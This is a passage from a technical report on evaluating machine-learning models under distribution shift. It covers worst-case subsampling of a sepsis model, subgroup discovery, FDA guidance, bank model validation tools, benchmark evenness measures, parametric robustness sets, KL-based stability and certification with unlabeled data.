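1. Choose the fraction. The evaluator calculates the model's performance on the worst subsample at many values of alpha and picks the largest alpha at which performance is unacceptable. Here the AUC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 at alpha = 0.05. The researchers set the minimum at 0.944, the AUC of a baseline model that stood in for an existing one, and the curve fell below it at about alpha = 0.1.
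2. Take the worst subsample of that size, in this case about 6,100 encounters, selected on the 91 chosen features.
3. Learn rules that describe it. A rule-learning algorithm called SIRUS fits many decision trees that try to predict whether a patient is in the worst subsample. It keeps conditions that recur across trees, because these are less likely to be accidents of the data. Each rule could combine up to three features.
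4. Check each rule. The researchers calculated the AUC among all patients who fit the rule, tested whether it was below 0.944, and corrected for the number of rules tested. They also dropped rules with a small effect, requiring a difference in expected loss of at least 0.4 standard deviations.

If no minimum performance is available in step 1, they suggest choosing the fraction for which the loss inside and outside the subsample differs most, relative to its spread.

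Thirteen subgroups passed, all of them rare. The table shows six.

| Subgroup | Patients | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia and a nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Sepsis and anemia | 606 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.95 |
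| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 | 0.92–0.94 |

The guarantee for R does not apply to the AUC figures. AFISP selects patients by their expected loss and calculates the AUC afterwards, so another subsample of the same size could have a lower AUC. The rules also cover more people than the worst subsample does. In cross-validation, SIRUS could identify 80% of the patients in the subsample and correctly exclude 86.3% of the others. There are nine times as many others, so only about 39% of the patients it flags would belong to the subsample. This is why the separate check in step 4 is necessary.

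That check is convincing for the subgroups at the top of the table but less so for those near the threshold. The interval for patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection includes 0.944. That interval corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.03 before any correction, but the paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for every subgroup. The test uses 100 resamples of the same patients and may treat them as independent evidence, which would make the p-values too small. The researchers also learned and tested the rules on the same evaluation data, and correcting for the number of rules does not remove that bias. Testing the finished rules on new patients would solve both problems.

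### How complete the list is

To see what AFISP missed, the researchers ran Slice Finder, an algorithm that checks every subgroup defined by at most two features. It found 748 subgroups on which the model performed poorly, including all 13 from AFISP. Many of the 748 contain nearly the same patients under different descriptions, and most resemble at least one of the 13. AFISP's list also contains near-duplicates, such as acute respiratory failure, with 1,137 patients, and acute respiratory failure without bronchitis, with 1,095 of the same patients.

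In a simulation with a known failing subgroup, the researchers took a quarter of the cases and flipped each label with 50% probability. Slice Finder identified this subgroup in 94.6% of 50 trials and AFISP in 83.4%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.073). In about one trial in six, AFISP therefore missed a large subgroup on which the model performed poorly. AFISP's advantage is speed, because the time an exhaustive search takes grows much faster with the number of features. The researchers tested up to 5,000 features.

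A steeply falling risk curve can reveal a problem even if SIRUS finds no rule that describes it. The weak group may have a shape that combinations of two or three features cannot express. A nearly constant curve means that the evaluator has found no weak group with the chosen features.

Once a subgroup is named, developers can also try to fix the problem. For patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, the researchers added training cases from the other hospitals and retrained the model. With 2,000 cases from the subgroup, the model's AUC on that subgroup reached the level of many other subgroups on the list, and its AUC for all patients also improved. A warning label makes more sense for a weakness that remains after such an attempt.

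Like the bound, AFISP covers only the kinds of patient that the evaluation data contain. All five hospitals belong to one network, so the researchers could not check the subgroups outside it. They also scored only one prediction per hospital stay, whereas a system in use updates its predictions throughout the stay, so a group with a good AUC could still get too many alerts or get them too late.

### Regulators

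The US Food and Drug Administration helped develop these methods. It funded the 2021 study with a $97,144 award, and some of its staff co-authored the 2024 paper. This involvement does not make worst-case subsampling a requirement, and the 2021 paper includes a disclaimer that its contents are not an official view of the agency.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a device's labeling explain its performance across important subgroups, such as those defined by patient sex, age, race, disease severity, geographic site or data collection equipment. Performance estimates should have confidence intervals, and the labeling should describe all known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*,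 the draft also refers to subgroup analysis as part of performance validation.

Manufacturers can follow this advice with a list of groups they choose in advance. A worst-case search could add combinations such as anemia and lung disease, and its results would fit under known limitations. But the draft is nonbinding, and a February 2026 copy of a planning list from the FDA's device center still had the final version among its future topics. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that guidance on AI is also a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

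The agency is at an earlier stage in its thinking about devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper to seek comments on risk assessment, evaluation before marketing and monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no current expectations for manufacturers.

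The method is also listed in the OECD's public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry reproduces the abstract of the 2021 paper, and the OECD says in a disclaimer that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools listed. The entry makes the method easier to find, but it is not evidence that anyone uses it.

### Model validation in banks

Banks face the same problem when the economy changes the mix of borrowers. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) recommends finding the variables whose shifts would hurt a model most and monitoring them. If the distance between a variable's current and historical distributions exceeds a threshold, the bank reviews whether to recalibrate or retrain the model.

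*PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-access Python toolbox that includes such tests, with examples from bank model validation. One diagnostic, documented in PiML's *Resilience*, scores a model on the worst 10%, 20% and so on of the test cases. The four ways to choose these cases differ in how close they come to the alpha-worst expected loss.

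- **Worst sample**, the default, ranks cases by the size of the model's own observed errors.
- **Hard sample** ranks them by how likely they are to be difficult for a separate XGBoost model.
- **Outer sample** takes the cases farthest from the average of the training data.
- **Worst cluster** divides the data into up to ten clusters of similar cases and takes the one with the worst performance.

The default selects on raw losses, as discussed earlier, so a bank that used accuracy to compare two models this way would learn only their overall error rates. A finer loss, such as squared error, also reflects the size of the errors, but chance errors still dominate the selection.

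The hard sample is closer to worst-case subsampling because a second model learns to predict from the inputs which 30% of the test cases the separate XGBoost model handled worst. All models under review then get the same cases, so the bank can compare them directly, as in the qSOFA comparison. However, these may not be the cases on which any of the models under review is weakest. The documented steps also fit the second model to the same test cases it ranks, without a separate fold. It can therefore memorize some chance errors, which may partly explain why the example model's accuracy is only about 50% at fractions below 0.4.

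The toolbox gives more information about which variables matter, because it ranks them by how much their distribution differs between the worst cases and the rest. One of its measures is the population stability index. For each range of a variable's values, the index takes the share of the worst cases in that range minus the share of the rest, multiplies this difference by the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, and sums the results. If 50% of the worst cases and 20% of the rest have a late payment, the index for that variable is 0.3 × ln(2.5) − 0.3 × ln(0.625) = 0.42. In the Taiwanese credit example, a repayment variable had the highest value, about 0.55, which PiML classifies as a significant change.

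An analyst can also hold one variable fixed, in which case the toolbox divides the cases into equal-sized bins by that variable and selects the worst fraction within each bin, much like selection with an immutable variable. In the credit example, holding the repayment variable fixed made that variable's index much smaller, so the analyst could see which other variables accompany large errors.

### Benchmarks for language models

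Average scores can hide weak areas in language models too. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models from five open families. They divided each benchmark into subdomains by grouping questions for which a model predicts similar answers, and measured how evenly the model performs across them. Their measure, HARMONY, is not an alpha-worst loss. If subdomain i makes up a share sᵢ of the benchmark and the model's accuracy there is aᵢ, then

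$$p_i \propto s_i\exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\bar a}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log p_i,$$

where ā is the average accuracy, k is the number of subdomains and b sets how quickly a subdomain loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the average. H is 1 if all subdomains are equally large and the model is equally accurate on all of them. It is lower if a few subdomains dominate the benchmark or if accuracy varies.

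The difference from R is easy to see with four subdomains of equal size and the error rate as the loss.

| Accuracy in the four subdomains | HARMONY | Average error | R at alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

HARMONY is the same for the first two models because an unusually good subdomain lowers it as much as an unusually bad one. It is highest for the third model, which is the least accurate. This fits its purpose, which is to measure whether the average represents the subdomains well. Someone choosing a model for uncertain use would need R, or at least the accuracy in each subdomain.

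The paper does show that the mix of questions can change a score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed 5% to 50% of the questions in each benchmark, choosing those most similar to others and removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ. On PubMedQA, a biomedical research benchmark, it shifted substantially and often significantly. Each pruned benchmark is only one of the many mixes that alpha = 0.5 allows, and the procedure does not search for the worst one, so the worst-case change could be larger.

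HARMONY fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose with size in Gemma and OLMo, so larger models did not reliably perform more evenly. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two OLMo models through training, HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily, while average accuracy improved only slightly and did not reflect most of that change.

An evaluator could calculate R from the same kind of data by filling the subsample with the subdomains that have the highest error rates first. The subdomains should then be the same for every model and reflect what users might ask about more often, such as medical or legal questions. Clusters based on a model's own predictions differ between models, and a company deploying a chatbot would struggle to predict whether such a cluster will become twice as common.

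## Other ways to define the set of shifts

The worst subsample always consists of real cases, but there may never be a hospital with that mix of cases. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) makes this objection with a simulated laboratory test.

Half of the simulated patients are sick. Doctors order the test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, and sick patients have higher results on average. The model uses whether the test was ordered and, if so, the result. It predicts that every untested patient is healthy, and that a tested patient is sick unless the result is very low. Its error rates follow from the simulation's formulas.

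| Patients | Share of the data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 37% | 0 |
| Healthy, tested | 13% | 0.69 |
| Sick, tested | 37% | 0.07 |
| Sick, untested | 13% | 1 |

The model's accuracy is 75%. If an evaluator holds disease status fixed and lets the selection depend on whether a doctor ordered the test, the worst subsample at any alpha below 0.27 contains only tested healthy patients and untested sick ones. This corresponds to a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick one, and the model's accuracy there is about 16%. An evaluator who chose alpha = 0.2 as a sensible precaution would be testing the model against an absurd policy.

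Raising alpha makes the policy less extreme but not more realistic. At alpha = 0.5, doctors in the worst subsample test 54% of the healthy and 46% of the sick, and accuracy is 53%. The overall testing rate in this example stays at 50% for every alpha, because the worst subsample only moves tests from sick patients to healthy ones. A hospital trying to save money would probably order fewer tests for everyone, and no choice of alpha singles out that change.

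### Letting a named mechanism change

Thams and colleagues ask the analyst to name the mechanism that may change, such as how doctors decide which tests to order, and to describe the change with a few parameters. The worst case is the choice of parameters that gives the highest expected loss. They call the set of distributions these parameters can produce a parametric robustness set.

Let W be the variable that the mechanism produces and Z the variables it depends on. The method requires the distribution of W given Z to belong to a conditional exponential family, which means that it has the form

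$$p(w\mid z) = g(w)\,\exp\big\{\theta(z)^\top T(w) - A(\theta(z))\big\}.$$

T(w) is a fixed summary of w, A makes the probabilities add up to 1, and θ may be any function of z. A shift replaces θ(z) with θ(z) + s(z; δ), where the analyst chooses the function s, and δ = 0 gives the original distribution. Every variable with a finite number of categories fits this form. For a yes-or-no variable, θ(z) is the log-odds. The form excludes some continuous distributions but includes the normal and gamma distributions.

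In the laboratory example, adding δ to the log-odds of a test multiplies the odds by e^δ. With δ = −1.05, each patient's odds fall to 35% of their old value. The testing rate drops from 27% to 11% among healthy patients, from 73% to 49% among sick patients, and from 50% to 30% overall. A second parameter can change the log-odds for sick patients alone.

Thams and colleagues imagine an analyst who shows each worst case to medical experts and narrows the set whenever they find it implausible.

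| Permitted change in testing | Worst case in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change for the healthy and for the sick | Every healthy patient tested, no sick one | 16% |
| Any common change, plus at most 1 in the log-odds of the sick | Nobody tested | 50% |
| A common change of at most 1.05 in the log-odds | 11% of the healthy and 49% of the sick tested | 69% |

The shift in the last row makes untested sick patients 1.9 times as common, so worst-case subsampling needs an alpha of about 0.52 to cover it. The worst-case accuracy at that alpha is 55%. An analyst who assumes a particular form for the change can raise the guaranteed accuracy to 69% without any data from the new hospital.

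That commitment can be wrong. If the new hospital tests half of its healthy patients and still 73% of its sick ones, the model's accuracy is 67%, which is below the 69% guaranteed under the narrowest set but well above the 55% from subsampling. Such a change is plausible, since Subbaswamy and colleagues warned in their sepsis study about hospitals that test patients widely.

The analyst also needs records of W and Z, and the rest of the data-generating process must stay the same. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes, the worst-case loss will be too optimistic. They regard the two approaches as complementary. Subsampling requires less of the analyst, so it seems the safer choice when nobody knows how a mechanism will change.

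Parametric sets have one clear technical advantage: they can contain a shift in the mean of a normally distributed variable, which no alpha fully covers, and combine it with changes in other mechanisms. By contrast, some alpha always covers a change of size δ in the log-odds of one yes-or-no variable, because that change makes no kind of case more than e^|δ| times as common.

### Searching for the worst parameters

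For any single δ, the analyst can calculate the density ratio and reweight the evaluation data. Finding the worst δ is harder. The reweighted loss can have many separate peaks, and a few very large weights can make it unreliable. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0 by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

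If the shift adds a single number δ to θ, the coefficients are

$$g = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\,T(W)\mid Z)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\,(T(W)-\mathbb{E}[T(W)\mid Z])^2\mid Z)\big].$$

The coefficient g measures whether the loss tends to be higher or lower when W is high, among cases with the same Z. In the laboratory example, the covariance between an error and a test order is 0.136 among the healthy and −0.183 among the sick. These average to g = −0.024, and H is 0.074. For δ = −1.05, the formula gives an error rate of 0.252 + 0.025 + 0.041 = 0.318, close to the exact 0.312. For δ = −5, when doctors order almost no tests, the formula gives an impossible error rate of 1.29, while the true rate is 0.49.

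To estimate g, the analyst fits one regression that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts T(W) from Z, multiplies the two residuals for each case and averages the products. This requires the model's recorded losses, but not density ratios or access to the model itself. Existing algorithms can then maximize the quadratic over all δ of length at most λ, even if it curves upward in some directions. The approximation error is at most half the squared length of δ times the largest change in the covariance used to compute H between the original distribution and the shifted one. The approximation is exact for squared error in a linear model when the mean of a normally distributed variable shifts.

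Thams and colleagues tested the search on a network that classifies faces as male or female. They generated the faces from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, so they could produce new images under any shift and measure the true accuracy. Each shift was a vector of 31 parameters with a length of at most 2, and each of 100 runs used 1,000 validation images.

The quadratic search found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while those found by a standard numerical search on the reweighted loss lowered it only to 88.9%. The quadratic search found the more harmful shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for the numerical search. In a typical worst case, older women were bald more often (10.9% instead of 4.7%) and young women wore lipstick less often (86.8% instead of 92.4%), which suggests that the network relies on these associations.

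The reweighted search also gave too low an estimate of accuracy under the shift it found, 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. It had probably picked parameters that gave large weights to chance errors. For larger shifts, Thams and colleagues got the most reliable estimates by using the quadratic to find the shift and reweighting to evaluate it.

| Length limit λ | True accuracy under the shift found by the quadratic | Forecast by the quadratic | Forecast by reweighting |
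|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

The face experiment compares two ways to search the same set of shifts. It doesn't show that real shifts fall inside such a set. The comparison with worst-case subsampling comes only from the laboratory simulation.

### How small a shift is enough to cause failure

Like the robustness threshold α*, stability measures start from an unacceptable loss and find the smallest shift that produces it, so nobody has to specify how large a shift to expect. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive, because engineers can more easily specify a tolerable error than a plausible shift size.

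Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the cases in Q. For a cost C and a threshold y, the stability is

$$I_y = \inf_Q\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[C]\ge y\} = \sup_{\lambda}\{\lambda y - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda C}]\}.$$

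In the closest population with an unacceptable cost, each case has a weight proportional to e^(λC), where λ is just large enough for the average cost to reach y. If C is the conditional expected loss μ, the shift changes only the distribution of the selection variables.

log(1/α*) is the smallest possible logarithm of the *largest* density ratio, and I_y is the smallest possible *average* logarithm. For the model with five kinds of case and a tolerance of 0.30, α* is 0.35, so log(1/α*) is 1.05, while I_y is 0.36. The table shows the two populations that just reach the tolerance.

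| Kind | μ | Evaluation data | Worst subsample at α* = 0.35 | Closest population by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 0.10 | 30% | 14% | 18% |
| C | 0.20 | 15% | 43% | 14% |
| D | 0.40 | 10% | 29% | 22% |
| E | 0.60 | 5% | 14% | 26% |

The KL population looks more like a real hospital's patients because it still includes easy cases, but kind E is more than five times as common in it as in the evaluation data. A reviewer can ask a hospital whether any kind of patient is more than 2.86 times as common there as in the evaluation data. It is much harder to ask whether the hospital's patients differ from that data by 0.36 units of KL divergence.

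*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) had earlier applied the same idea to statistical findings. The s-value is e^(−D), where D is the smallest KL divergence at which an estimate, such as a regression slope, becomes zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift would overturn the finding. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but they prefer to use s-values for ranking and say that any cut-off should depend on the expected shift. In the five-kind example, the s-value for the gap between the tolerance and the loss is e^(−0.36) = 0.70, which would count as unstable by the 0.6 cut-off.

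The directional s-value changes only the distribution of chosen variables and keeps the distribution of everything else given those variables fixed. The paper demonstrates it on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope and p-value. For the dataset with a noisy straight-line relationship, the general s-value is 0.465 but the directional s-value for the input is 0, so changing the input distribution alone cannot reduce the slope to zero. For the dataset whose points lie on a curve, both values are 0.63. As with subsampling, the choice of variables can determine whether a result looks fragile.

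This measure also takes more data to estimate at severe thresholds. Namkoong and colleagues prove that if costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimation error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) for y = 2 but only like n^(−1/4) for y = 4. Halving the error at y = 4 therefore takes roughly 16 times as much data, rather than four times as much, and no other estimator can avoid this over the class of distributions they study. Their results also assume that one can observe the costs, whereas μ has to be estimated.

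In one of their applications, two models trained on 2015 data to predict health care use had almost the same accuracy that year but very different accuracy in later years. They report that the designs their measure ranked as most stable kept performing well across the shifts they tried.

### Other distances and cases outside the data

Different distances can give quite different bounds for the same hospital. The hospital in the earlier example (20% A, 20% B, 20% C, 25% D and 15% E) has a true risk of 0.26. Suppose an evaluator sets the limit on each distance just high enough to include this hospital.

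| Distance from P | Limit that includes the hospital | Highest risk in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 3 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence | 0.232 | 0.267 |
| Chi-squared: average squared deviation of the ratio from 1 | 0.575 | 0.261 |

The averaged distances give tighter bounds here because the hospital's shift is moderate for most kinds of case. However, the limits of 0.232 and 0.575 depend on knowing the hospital's exact mix. An evaluator who knows only that no ratio exceeds 3 cannot use them, because some populations that meet this condition have a KL divergence as high as 0.88. The KL set also includes a population in which E is four times as common, so neither set contains the other. The choice between them should depend on what the evaluator knows.

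A limit on the covariate shift can also guide training. *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* chooses a small subset of the training data that keeps the estimated bound on the worst-case test error low. The theory mainly covers convex training problems, with approximations for deep networks.

None of the distances in the table allow shifts that add kinds of case that never occur under P, because adding one makes the distance infinite. Parametric robustness sets have the same limitation, because their shifted distributions cover exactly the same cases as P.

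Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, remove this restriction with optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its cases. Each case starts with weight 1. Giving it weight w and moving it from ẑ to z costs

$$c_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z) + c_2\,\phi(w),$$

where d is the squared distance between the inputs and φ is a penalty for changing the weight. With φ(w) = w log w − w + 1, the penalty corresponds to the KL divergence. The stability of a model is the lowest total cost that brings its expected loss up to a chosen level. If c₁ is infinite, no case can move and only reweighting remains, so the measure reduces to the KL-based ones. If c₂ is infinite, the cases can move but their weights stay the same.

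Suppose a model errs on 15% of patients, the unacceptable level is 20%, and only moves are allowed. The smallest perturbation that reaches 20% changes the inputs of the 5% of patients who are closest to being misclassified. If their average squared distance from a misclassified input is 0.04, the size of the perturbation is c₁ × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002c₁.

The moved cases can lie outside the evaluation data, for instance a patient older than anyone in it. But the cost function is infinite for any change in the outcome, so each moved patient keeps the outcome of the original one. That is reasonable for measurement errors, since a wrong entry in a record doesn't change the patient's disease. For patients who really are older, it is an assumption, because the data include no outcomes for patients of that age. The evaluator also has to decide how many years of age count as much as one unit of a blood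 test, and the method needs the model itself to calculate losses at the new inputs.

### With unlabeled data from the new site

If a hospital can supply its patients' inputs but not yet their outcomes, estimated density ratios can replace the worst case. The estimates contain errors, so a guarantee has to allow for them.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, derive such a guarantee for conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible outcomes and makes the sets large enough to keep the rate of misses below a target. With high probability, the miss rate at the new site exceeds the target by at most

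$$\Delta_w\Delta_s + \Delta_{\mathrm{shift}} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Δ_w is the average error in the density ratios, and Δ_s is half the range of the chance of a miss across inputs, at the threshold where that range is widest. Suppose Δ_w is 0.2. If the chance of a miss ranges from 0.05 to 0.60 across patients, Δ_s is 0.275 and the product Δ_wΔ_s is 0.055. If it ranges only from 0.10 to 0.14, Δ_s is 0.02 and the product is 0.004. Errors in the ratios therefore matter little for a model that does about equally well on everyone.

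Δ_shift accounts for changes in the outcome given the inputs, and unlabeled data contain no information about it. The evaluator cannot calculate Δ_w either, although a small effective sample size can reveal that the reweighting has failed. Lou and Luo stress that "absence of alarm is not evidence of safety." In their experiments, a method that did not adjust for the shift missed its target more often as the calibration data grew, because more data only reduced its uncertainty about the wrong distribution.

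*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) allows for cases where no guarantee is possible. It studies a system that may decline to answer difficult questions. The operator promises that, at the new site, the system will answer at least a given share of the questions and that at most a given share of those answers will be wrong. Without a minimum share of answers, the system could meet the error limit by answering almost nothing. The procedure checks a fixed list of confidence thresholds and either certifies one or refuses to certify any.

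The hospital with 25% D and 15% E shows what the unlabeled data add. Suppose the operator wants answers for at least 50% of patients, with at most 15% of those answers wrong. If the model answers only for kinds A, B and C, it covers 60% of this hospital's patients and is wrong on 11.7% of them, so an operator who knows the exact mix can promise to meet both targets. With only the limit of 3 on the density ratio, the operator would have to refuse, because the error rate among answered patients could be as high as 18%. If the operator wanted answers for 70% of patients, the model would have to answer for some of kind D, and at least 15.7% of its answers would be wrong, so the operator would have to refuse even with more data.

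A refusal can also result from too little data. The closer the promise is to the best the model can do, the more labeled cases the procedure needs. In simulations, the number grew with the inverse square of the gap between the two, so halving the gap took about four times as many cases. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator knows only an upper limit on the density ratios, no procedure can match the performance possible with known ratios, however large the samples. Their practical version therefore assumes that the ratio is constant within groups of cases that the evaluator defines beforehand.

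In an audit of 1,024 settings, certificates were rare under this assumption unless the exact density ratios were known. The procedure certified 583 settings with exact ratios but only 8 with estimated ones, and a baseline that guards against the worst case certified none. Neither version of the procedure violated its guarantee in any setting, whereas a method that simply plugged in estimates had significant violations in 662.

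On a real task, the procedure did not certify a question-answering system that moved from SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia, to NewsQA, which is based on news articles. According to a later estimate, the system could not have met the required share of answers at any of the error limits tried.

| Method | Main assumption | Required data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case subsampling | No kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common; loss given the selection variables stays the same | Labeled evaluation data | Highest expected loss and the worst subsample |
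| Robustness threshold | The same, with a tolerated loss in place of α | Labeled evaluation data | Smallest acceptable α |
| Parametric robustness set | A named mechanism changes in a stated form; the rest stays the same | Losses and the variables of that mechanism | Worst parameters and an estimate of their loss |
| KL stability or s-value | No new kinds of case | Evaluation data | Smallest KL divergence that causes failure |
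| Transport-based stability | Stated costs for moving and reweighting cases; moved cases keep their outcomes | Labeled evaluation data and the model | Smallest perturbation that causes failure |
| Robust coreset selection | Covariates stay within a set range; convex training or an approximation | Training data | Smaller training set and an estimated error bound |
| Certificate with estimated ratios | Bounded ratios with a known structure; outcomes given the inputs stay the same | Labeled evaluation data and unlabeled data from the new site | Certified threshold or a refusal |
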